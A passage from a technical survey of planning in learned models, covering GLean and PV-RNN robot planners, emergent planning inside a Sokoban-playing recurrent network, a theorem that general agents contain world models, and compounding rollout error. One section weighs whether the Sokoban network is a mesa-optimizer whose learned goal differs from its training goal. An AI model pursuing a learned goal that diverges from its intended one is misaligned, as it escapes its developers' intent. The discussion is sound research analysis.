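Such a network uses its hidden state and latent variables such as c to predict what the robot will sense and where its joints will be. It is not a forward model in the sense used here, because it takes no action as input. An ordinary feedback controller moves the joints to the predicted angles and so serves as a simple inverse model.

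This arrangement comes from active inference, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It holds that an agent can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its senses either by changing its internal state to fit what it senses or by moving until what it senses fits the prediction. In GLean, the network predicts an arm movement that ends at the goal, and the controller moves the arm to match the prediction.

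### A whole movement from one starting state

Tani's 1996 navigating robot used a forward model to search over actions. Arie, Endo and colleagues (2009), in *Creating novel goal-directed actions at criticality*, searched over a recurrent network's initial hidden states instead of actions. When such a network runs on its own predictions, its initial state determines everything that follows, so one network can store many movements. Training adjusts one set of weights for all the movements and a separate initial state for each.

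Their small humanoid robot learned five ways of handling a two-coloured block, such as knocking it over when it stood upright or lifting it onto a pedestal when it lay flat. A tutor demonstrated each action from three block positions, giving 15 recordings. The new goal was to get an upright block to lie on the pedestal, so the robot had to knock it over and then lift it. Part of the network was chaotic, meaning tiny differences in its starting state grow quickly. The researchers hoped the chaos would combine the learned actions into new ones.

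The starting state had two adjustable numbers. The planner tried 100 pairs on a grid, ran a rollout from each and compared the predicted images with the goal. One pair matched, and its rollout combined behaviours in a way that nobody had taught. When Arie and colleagues raised both numbers by 0.01, the block in the rollout stood up by itself at the end, which no real block would do. The robot failed with the matching pair and succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with nearby pairs. The researchers then added the two successes to the training data and continued training, after which the robot reached the goal in more than 70% of trials.

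*Generating Goal-Directed Visuomotor Plans Based on Learning* (Choi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2018) replaced the grid with gradients. The planner starts from a random initial state and generates a sequence of images and joint angles. It measures the error in the first image and in the goal image, then uses backpropagation through time to correct the initial state while the weights stay fixed. It also sets the time of arrival by comparing the goal image with every predicted image, multiplying the error by 1.01 for each step that passes to slightly favour early arrival. The goal can be an image alone, because the network has learned which joint angles go with which images.

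With 100 recordings for each task, a real arm reached new positions to within 4 centimetres in 84% of trials. It touched a marker and then a second point in 75%, and it grasped a cylinder and placed it on a target in 48%. Most failures in the last task happened at the grasp, where an error of 2 centimetres was often enough to cause failure. The arm carried out its plan without feedback from the camera, so it could not correct such errors as it moved. Once the arm held the cylinder, it placed it correctly 94% of the time. With only 25 recordings, the success rate for reaching fell from 84% to 45%.

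### A latent choice at every step

A starting state has to settle every later decision in advance. GLean spreads the decisions over time. It uses a network called PV-RNN, which Ahmadi and Tani (2018) introduced in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*. In GLean's version, each time step has four parts:

- Prior: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | dₜ₋₁)
- Hidden state: dₜ = f(dₜ₋₁, zₜ)
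- Prediction: xₜ = g(dₜ)
- Posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ; Aₜ)

The hidden state d consists of deterministic units, and z consists of a few random units. The prediction x contains the joint angles and everything else the robot senses. The prior is a normal distribution whose mean and spread the network computes from the previous hidden state, so it describes how a practised movement usually continues from that state. Several layers run at different speeds, so slow units can represent the overall course of a movement and fast units its details.

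PV-RNN resembles the RSSM but has no action input and no encoder. In place of an encoder, each step of each recording has its own adjustable vector, the adaptive vector Aₜ, which sets the mean and spread of the posterior. The network never receives the recording as input. Backpropagation through time adjusts Aₜ using the errors at step t and all later steps, so Aₜ can store information about those later steps.

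Training adjusts the weights and the adaptive vectors to maximise

L = Σₜ { ln p(x̄ₜ | dₜ) − w · KL[q(zₜ; Aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | dₜ₋₁)] }

averaged over random draws of z, where x̄ₜ is the recorded observation. The first term measures accuracy. The second, called complexity, measures how far the latent variables depart from the prior, and the weight w sets how much that counts. At the first step, the prior is a fixed standard normal distribution with its own weight.

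In PV-RNN, a large w encourages memorising. The prior is learned, so a heavy penalty pushes it to predict each zₜ almost exactly, which is easiest if the whole sequence is fixed from the start. Ahmadi and Tani trained the network on sequences of zeros and ones in which every third symbol was random. With a large w, the network reproduced the training sequences exactly, including the random symbols. With a very small w, it got even the predictable symbols wrong. It captured the probabilities best with intermediate values.

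To make a plan, GLean keeps the trained weights and infers new adaptive vectors:

1. Set all the adaptive vectors to zero.
2. Generate a sequence from the first step to the last.
3. Compare the first step with the current situation and the last step with the goal.
4. Backpropagate these two errors and the complexity penalty, and adjust the adaptive vectors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times for several candidate plans, and keep the one with the best score.

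The score is

L_plan = ln p(x̄₁ | d₁) + ln p(x̄_T | d_T) − w · Σₜ KL[q(zₜ; Aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | dₜ₋₁)]

where x̄₁ is the current situation and x̄_T the goal. Nothing specifies the steps in between, so only the network's learned dynamics and the penalty keep them close to practised movements.

The penalty for a given shift from the prior is larger where the recordings varied less. Suppose the planner moves the mean of zₜ by 0.2 from the prior's mean without changing the spread. The divergence is 0.02 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 2 if the standard deviation is 0.1. At a fork where half the recordings turn left and half turn right, the prior can be wide, and the penalty for either turn is then small. Where all the recordings run straight ahead, the penalty for a turn is large.

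### Two goal regions and the gap between them

Matsumoto and Tani first tested GLean on a point moving in a plane. They drew 30-step paths by hand, starting from one corner and reaching a fork after about 10 steps. From there half the paths led to a region at the top left and half to a region at the bottom right. They trained three networks, with a weak, an intermediate and a strong w, and used each to plan paths to 20 new goals inside the two regions.

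The network with the weak penalty ended closest to the goals, but its paths were noisy and their average error was nearly twice that of the intermediate network. The strong penalty gave smoother paths that tended to miss the goal. It also fixed the direction of the paths too early. When the researchers set the first latent state to that of a recorded leftward path and sampled the later states at random, all 60 generated paths went left. With the intermediate penalty, 70% went left and the rest could still turn right at the fork.

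Ten further goals lay between the two regions. The researchers could draw paths to these goals, so they were reachable, but none of the recorded paths went straight on at the fork. GLean did not reach these goals and instead planned paths that turned left towards the familiar region. A prior learned from practice penalises an untried movement as much as an impossible one, because neither appears in the recordings.

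### An arm that moves a block

In the second experiment, a simulated arm with eight joints had to grasp one of two blocks and place it on one of two discs. The positions of the blocks and discs varied by a few centimetres. Each network trained on the same 120 movements, each 80 steps long. The goal specified only where the gripper and the blocks should end up, and the arm carried out each plan without correcting it along the way.

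Matsumoto and Tani compared GLean with two other planners. One inferred a random starting state, as in a later version of Choi and colleagues' method. The other used a recurrent forward model and searched for the joint angles by gradient descent. Matsumoto and Tani tested each planner on 20 new situations and repeated the test ten times for the two planners that involve chance. All errors are on a scale where each variable runs from 0 to 1.

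| Planner | One-step prediction error | Error along the plan | Error at the goal in the plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLean | 0.0086 | 0.0230 | 0.000069 | 86% |
| Initial-state inference | 0.0107 | 0.0257 | 0.000078 | 68% |
| Forward model | 0.0119 | 0.1504 | 0.0068 | 0% |

GLean's result depended heavily on the weight w. With w at half the intermediate value, success fell from 86% to 51.5%, and with w at 2.5 times that value it fell to 60.5%. Both are lower than the 68% for initial-state inference. The researchers picked the best of the three settings using the same 20 situations as in the comparison, so 86% may be somewhat too high. They found no way to set w except trial and error, although a preliminary study suggested that the choice matters less with plenty of training data.

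The weak penalty again gave plans that ended closest to the goal, but it had the lowest success rate of the three. The arm had to grasp the block halfway through the movement, and the weak penalty allowed larger errors at that point. The fit between a plan's last predicted step and the goal is therefore a poor guide to whether the plan will work.

### Why the forward model scored zero

The forward model failed even though it predicted the next step almost as well as the other models. Matsumoto and Tani suspect that it failed because nothing restricted the joint sequences the planner could try. The search could then combine joint angles in ways that reach the goal only in the model.

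This is plausible, but the one-step errors are weak evidence for it. Matsumoto and Tani measured them on demonstrated movements, with the true joint angles and observations as input. The results show that the forward model had learned those movements, but not how well it predicts the unfamiliar sequences its planner tried, or what happens when it runs on its own predictions for 80 steps.

The planner's plans also missed the goal in the model's predictions, with a predicted error about 100 times that of GLean. False predictions alone don't explain this, because a planner that exploited them should still have reached the goal in the model. Vanishing gradients or a local minimum could have made the search fail. GLean and initial-state inference also backpropagate through 80 steps, but their networks have learned to generate whole movements, so even a poor first guess probably produces something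 like a practised movement, which the search can then adjust.

Matsumoto and Tani also argue that the latent space makes the search easier because it has fewer dimensions. The difference in dimensions was modest in this experiment. The forward-model planner had to find 8 joint angles for each of 80 steps, or 640 numbers. GLean had 6 latent variables per step and had to find a mean and a spread for each, or 480 means and 480 spreads. Initial-state inference had only 60 latent variables in total and did worse than GLean. The number of latent variables probably matters less than what they generate and how strongly the prior constrains them.

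Initial-state inference penalises only unusual starting states and has no learned prior for the later steps, yet it succeeded in 68% of trials. It therefore closed most of the gap between 0% and 86% without GLean's step-by-step prior. Generating joint angles and observations together may have mattered more than that prior.

A fairer test would give the forward model a comparable restriction. A network could learn from the same 120 recordings how likely each action is in each situation, π(aₜ | hₜ), and the planner could then minimise

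J = ‖x̄_T − x̂_T‖² − β · Σₜ ln π(aₜ | hₜ)

where x̂_T is the predicted final state and β is the weight of the penalty on unfamiliar actions. Matsumoto and Tani did not include such a planner, though they suggest that a model-free component could supply the missing prior. They also did not test the forward model with a sampling search such as CEM, or with replanning.

PlaNet planned well on most of its tasks using a recurrent forward model without a penalty of this kind. However, it planned only 12 actions ahead, replanned after every action, and kept training on the results of its own plans. The forward model in the arm experiment was trained on a fixed set of demonstrations and used to plan 80 steps once, without replanning. The score of zero is evidence against unrestricted gradient search under those conditions, but it does not show that forward models in general are unsuitable for planning.

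### Planning while moving, and recognising a goal

GLean made its plans before the robot moved. *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) extended it to planning during the movement. The extended version, T-GLean, keeps a window of recent time steps and a window of future ones. It adjusts the latent variables in the recent window until the network reproduces what the robot has sensed, and those in the future window until the predicted outcome matches the goal. It makes both adjustments together at every time step, much as REPRISE infers the situation and the plan in one loop.

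T-GLean also predicts at every step which goal the current movement serves. A goal can therefore be a continuing activity, such as circling an obstacle, as well as a place to reach. In a simulation, an agent had to pass an obstacle and stop at a chosen point on a line. Seven demonstrations were enough for it to reach new points reliably. These points lay among the practised ones, so they did not require a new kind of movement, as the gap beyond the fork did.

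In another test, the demonstrations included short and long routes to similar goals. T-GLean planned the short route only about half the time, which matched its share of the demonstrations. The prior reflects how often people took a route, regardless of whether the route was good. When the researchers added a penalty for late arrival, T-GLean planned the short route over 90% of the time.

The same network can infer the goal of an observed movement. It receives the observations but no goal, and adjusts the latent variables until its predictions fit the observations. The latent variables then determine the predicted goal. When an agent circled the obstacle, the network at first predicted that the agent would stop on the line, since most of the training movements did. The mismatch grew as the agent kept turning, and after some time the prediction switched to circling.

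The researchers then tested T-GLean on Torobo, a humanoid robot, controlling 14 joints in its arms and hips. The network learned from 120 demonstrations of grasping a cylinder and placing it on a platform, and 80 of grasping it and swinging it up and down. The camera tracked the cylinder, and the network received only the two angles of the head, which kept planning fast enough for real time. The average deviation was about 10% of the data range for placing and 1.5% for swinging. The researchers attribute the larger error in placing partly to imprecise tracking at the far edge of the workspace.

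When a person moved the cylinder instead, the network recognised swinging in all five trials and placing in three of five. It became unreliable when the person's movement differed from the robot's own. The researchers left open whether the robot could recover after dropping the cylinder, but expected it might first have to learn from examples of failure.

### When the goal depends on something unseen

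Some goals require an agent to find something out first, so Friston's version of active inference includes expected information gain in a plan's score. GLean and T-GLean leave this term out. *Active Inference with Dynamic Planning and Information Gain in Continuous Space* (2025) added it in a successor called EFE-GLean and tested how much the omission matters.

The agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze, with the goal in the left or the right arm. The colour of the floor at the bottom of the T indicates which arm is correct. The 80 training runs covered both goal positions and included runs with and without a visit to the coloured floor. T-GLean always headed straight for one of the arms without checking the colour, and it found the goal no more often than chance.

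The missing term explains why T-GLean's planning did not favour looking, and its search method may have made the problem worse. The latent variables generate both what the agent will see and how it will move, so the search can fit the goal by choosing latent values that put the goal in the nearest arm. The penalty for this is small because the goal was there in half of the training runs. In the earlier gust example, a planner of this kind could choose the wind direction along with the push. A forward-model planner can choose only the actions, although it still has to average over the possible outcomes to avoid the same mistake.

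EFE-GLean generates 100 possible futures and scores each by how well it fits the goal and how much it would reveal about hidden states. When the predicted futures differ widely, it gives less weight to the goal and more to information. The agent consistently checked the colour first and then went to the correct arm. It had to remember the colour to choose correctly. When the researchers halved the past window to 30 steps in a version with an added obstacle, the agent still checked the colour but sometimes went to the wrong arm.

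Two other recent papers address problems that the arm experiment left open. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) adds feedforward networks to a three-level PV-RNN so that it can handle much richer sensory input than a few joint angles and coordinates. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) combines a world model for robot navigation with a learned action generator, which the forward-model baseline lacked.

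The weight of the prior still needs tuning, and the best value may change while a robot is acting. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026), a robot that interacts physically with a person switches between a weaker and a stronger prior, depending on how poorly the network has recently reproduced what the robot sensed. In some interactions, the network fitted recent observations well but still predicted the person's next movements poorly.

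## Planning that arises in recurrent networks trained without an explicit model

The planners described so far all contain a network trained to predict. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found a recurrent network that builds a plan in its hidden state before it acts, although it was trained on reward alone and not to plan or to predict the next observation. One would expect a network trained this way to learn a policy that reacts to each situation without looking ahead.

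### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board whose outer ring is wall. A program generates hundreds of thousands of these levels, so an agent can't rely on memorised solutions.

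Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network on this game. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state has the layout of the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so its hidden state can be pictured as a stack of 32 maps, called channels. Each update computes a square's new values from the 3×3 block of squares around it, using the same weights, or kernel, everywhere on the board. The best-known version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all of them three times, called ticks, before each move.

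The agent received a reward for putting a box on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Like Dreamer's critic, part of the network learned to estimate future reward, but the training did not require the network to predict the next board.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and perform better with more time to compute. The table shows the percentage of new levels each network solved after 20 million and one billion training steps.

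| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (large, non-recurrent) | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A (consults a model) | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM without the board layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC (built to resemble tree search) | 1 | 57 |

The ResNet eventually came close to the DRC, so a high score on these levels does not require recurrence. Recurrence is also not sufficient, since the ordinary LSTM did much worse than the DRC, and the board-shaped hidden state evidently matters a great deal. The DRC also transferred well to more crowded boards. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a DRC with one layer and one tick.

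The researchers tested the effect of thinking time by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while the ordinary LSTM did not improve. An agent that responded to each image in a fixed way would not benefit from receiving the same image again.

An explicit search could still do better given enough time. On the hardest levels, a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

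### Walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so this "pacing" seems wasteful.

The researchers suspected that moving in circles gives the agent's network time to compute. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of these early circles disappeared when the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same route as before for 30 steps or more.

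They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so, but the total number of steps spent standing still or circling hardly changed. Some of the circling is probably accidental, but most of it seems to be a way of waiting.

The rewards explain how training can favour circling. Finishing a level earns 10, and a circle of six steps loses 0.6. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller rewards for single boxes, circling increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. That is plausible on hard levels but not on easy ones. Jensen and colleagues' agent faced a similar trade-off, but its designers had given it a separate option to imagine.

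Standing still for six extra steps raised this network's success rate by 4.7%, so pacing does not provide all the benefit of waiting. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

### Reading the plan and changing it

We can't tell from better results after a pause what the network computes during it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3). They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. This definition does not require a separate model.

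They used linear probes, which are small classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. For any square, one probe received the 32 numbers that a layer stored there and predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct answers came from what the agent did in the rest of the game. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board, so the network must have computed most of the information that the probes extracted from its layers.

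The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first follow a short route that is blocked and then switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps (15 ticks), the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

Taufeeque and colleagues got similar results in 2024. Their probe for box movements found at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely predicted pushes and has a maximum of 100. On hard levels, the score rose by 0.96 points per step while the agent was circling, compared with 0.60 at similar times when it was not. A non-recurrent ResNet also contained a readable plan, but it computed this plan from scratch at every move, and extra steps did not improve it.

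A probe can also detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the hidden state and observed what the agent did. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state on the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads into it.

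The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers changed, and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 28 to 34% of the walking levels and 4 to 32% of the pushing levels. The plan therefore influences what the agent does, although changing it often failed to redirect the box.

The plan and the benefit of thinking time also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional levels the copy solved when given five steps to think.

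### How the weights build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to the weights that produce it. Single channels show the plan directly, so the researchers did not need probes. For example, a "box right" channel has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The researchers call 59 of the network's 96 channels path channels. Of these, 20 represent the movements of boxes, 10 represent those of the agent, and 29 represent a mixture of directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have an unclear meaning.

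Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start a path by activating path channels on nearby squares. Other kernels extend the path forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Suppose a box is on square 0 of a corridor and its target is square 6, so the agent has to push it right from each of the squares 0 to 5. At first, the "box right" channel is active only on squares 0 and 5. One update adds squares 1 and 4, and the next completes the path by adding 2 and 3. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken five updates.

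Other kernels extend a path around corners, for example by activating "box down" where a "box right" path ends. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. A negative value stops the path, and the same kernels that extended the path carry the negative value back along it. A path that reaches a dead end is therefore erased from its end towards its beginning, until another route can replace it. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative values at a dead end on a 20×20 level, the path stayed and the network planned to push the box through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for the next ten moves or so.

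Two routes for the same box can be active at once. Where the routes diverge, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other, and only the one with the higher value stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight difference was enough for one to suppress the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes remained active. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

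The channels for the agent's movements copy the path of the box, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. They also add a path from the agent to the box. The last eight channels pick out the next move from this plan.

To test how much the network depends on the plan, the researchers erased what certain channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

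They also edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to make the agent take a different action. The table shows how often this worked and the results for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
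| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels only pass on a choice the network has already made. The score for the box channels is better evidence, but it is only slightly higher than the probe's. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was pushing one.

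### Making the plan reach further

On boards much larger than those used in training, path values fade as a path grows, so its two halves may never meet. Taufeeque and colleagues countered this by multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant. The network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so a small classifier took their place and read off the next move. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, which had defeated it at 30×30 before. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix credits 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

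A simplified calculation shows why the factor has to be right. Suppose a path value keeps 80% of its strength with each new square. After ten squares, 11% is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, so 66% is left after ten squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the value grows until it drowns out the signals that should correct it. The plan can therefore fade or explode, much as gradients do in long rollouts.

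The success supports the researchers' account of how paths grow. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. One would expect that to be enough if those channels alone formed the plans, so something in the other channels probably also matters for long plans.

### How much of a forward model the network contains

The DRC's kernels contain parts of a forward model. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, that a box can't enter a wall, and that the agent must stand on the side of the box opposite the direction of the push.

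Taufeeque and colleagues describe no component that predicts the whole next board from the current board and a move. A designer therefore couldn't extract a model from the network and search it with CEM, as they could with PlaNet's. The researchers also can't yet explain when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. The 2024 study includes a simple level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. Planning each box's path largely separately could lead to this mistake, but the study does not establish the cause.

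Even so, the network plans in the sense used here, since it compares actions by their predicted consequences. It keeps alternative paths, extends them according to the rules of the game, drops those that hit a wall and acts on those that remain. It also plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, though the evidence for evaluation is weaker than for the other two conditions. They inferred evaluation mainly from examples in which the arrows changed, and the later work on the weights supplied a mechanism for it.

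It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They found no representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time that a level required was only weakly related to how much computation A*, a standard search algorithm, needed.

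The later study did find competing paths. It also found that the strength of a path's activation works somewhat like a value, although it does not reflect the path's length. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly finished paths, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and the network took the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

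### Has the network become an optimiser?

On this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal search. The term dates from 2019 and reflects a worry that the learned goal may differ from the training goal. They see a harmless difference of this kind in the DRC, because the reward penalises every step while the path values do not depend on length.

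The claim is reasonable if an optimiser is anything that tries out routes internally until one reaches a target. It is weaker if an optimiser must compare complete plans by some measure and choose the best, because the DRC mostly settles on the first route that connects. The researchers cite a learned value function as support, but elsewhere they say more cautiously that the path values resemble a value function and differ from one in several ways. The experiments also don't show the network continuing to pursue a goal when doing so reduces its reward, which is the case the worry concerns.

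It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond one design and one game. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions, so the result is not a fluke of one training run. But the DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its hidden state has a place for every square, and it applies the same update at each one, just as the game applies the same rules. A network without this layout would have to represent paths differently, if it represented them at all. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

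In ForageWorld, an environment that Simmons-Edler and colleagues introduced in 2025, agents must avoid predators and find food patches that run out, in a large area that they can see only part of. Unlike Sokoban, the task requires remembering what is out of view. Recurrent agents trained on reward alone, without a separate memory module or world model, behaved in structured ways that resemble planning. However, learned habits can look like planning from outside, so such behaviour is weaker evidence than a plan that researchers can read and edit.

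### What competence at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds at enough different goals, its choices contain the information needed to reconstruct a forward model of its environment. They do this without examining the internals of any network.

The proof treats the agent as a black box that receives a goal and returns actions. Suppose a cart stands on ice, and a push moves it with an unknown probability p. After each push, the agent brings the cart back to the same place. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. If it first presses the left button, at most k of the next ten pushes must succeed. If it first presses the right button, more than k must succeed. A good agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of meeting the goal.

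If p is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so with k = 6 the agent presses the right button. The chance of more than seven is 0.38, so with k = 7 it presses the left one. The agent switches buttons between k = 6 and k = 7, so the researcher can infer that p is about 0.7.

Richens and colleagues show that this works for every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

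|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the reconstructed probability. The depth n is the most subgoals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is its failure rate, so it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error in P̂ is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

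The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must choose its actions deterministically, and the limit on its failure rate must hold for every goal the proof uses. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the last condition by failing completely at some goals. The reconstruction still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

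Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For partly random agents in a fully visible environment, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the guaranteed accuracy is lower. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

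No such result is possible for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, because any such agent will have learned a model. This conclusion depends on what it means to have a model. Using their theorem, one could extract a forward model from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, although the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the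 world.

Another objection is that the goals in the proof are very close to questions about probabilities. Choosing between "at most six" and "more than six" successes is a bet on p, so an agent that always bets well must know something about p almost by definition. A household robot might fetch any object on request and still do badly at such bets, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing about its model. The theorem also does not cover the DRC, which learned a single kind of task.

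Even where the theorem applies, the reconstructed model can miss rare events, even dangerous ones such as a fall down the stairs. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 can be as large as 0.005, five times the probability itself.

The Sokoban studies and the theorem also use different standards for a world model. Some researchers use the term for any network that represents the current state of its environment, such as the positions of pieces on a board. Richens and colleagues require an approximation, with bounded error, of how actions change the state. The DRC goes beyond the first standard because its kernels encode effects of actions. However, Taufeeque and colleagues did not extract a complete transition function whose errors they could measure.

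Probes and black-box questions can also disagree about the same agent, because a probe can find knowledge that doesn't affect the agent's choices, which questions about goals would miss. The black-box method also requires many questions. The small world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so asking about each one 100 times would take 200,000 questions, and a robot that sees through a camera has vastly more than 20 states.

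## Prediction errors that grow along an imagined trajectory

Richens and colleagues' theorem bounds a model's error on single transitions. A planner chains many transitions, so a model with only a small error on each one can still predict the final state badly.

Suppose friction cuts the real cart's speed by 10% at each step, but the model predicts a constant speed. The cart coasts from position 0 with a speed of 1. The model's predicted position is off by 0.1 after one step, about 1.3 after five, and about 12 after 20, when the real cart has reached 7.9 and the imagined one 20.

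A test of one-step predictions would hardly reveal this problem. If the model received the true position and speed before each prediction, its 20 errors would add up to only 0.88. In the rollout, nothing corrects the imagined speed, so it stays at 1 and the position error grows at every step.

This model applies the same wrong rule everywhere. A neural network can also fail in another way, because its slightly wrong predictions, when fed back as inputs, may be unlike any input it received under teacher forcing. In a recurrent network, these errors also enter the hidden state.

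### How fast the error can grow

Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let L, the sensitivity or Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the action is the same. If the imagined state is off by e, the next one is off by at most Le, the old error after stretching, plus a new error of ε. Starting from a correct state, the error after k steps is therefore at most

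ε + Lε + L²ε + … + Lᵏ⁻¹ε = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or kε if L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers random environments. With an ε of 0.1, the limits are:

| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 5.7 | 116 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 665 | 128 million |

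When L is below 1, old errors shrink and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 1 in the first row. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three patterns for predictions in a latent space.

Asadi and colleagues show that L can be the sensitivity of the real system or of the model, whichever is smaller. If L is the model's sensitivity, ε only has to hold for states that the real system visits, which researchers can check with recordings. If L is the real system's sensitivity, ε also has to hold for the imagined states, for which there may be no recordings. A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate rollout, even when the real system's sensitivity is low.

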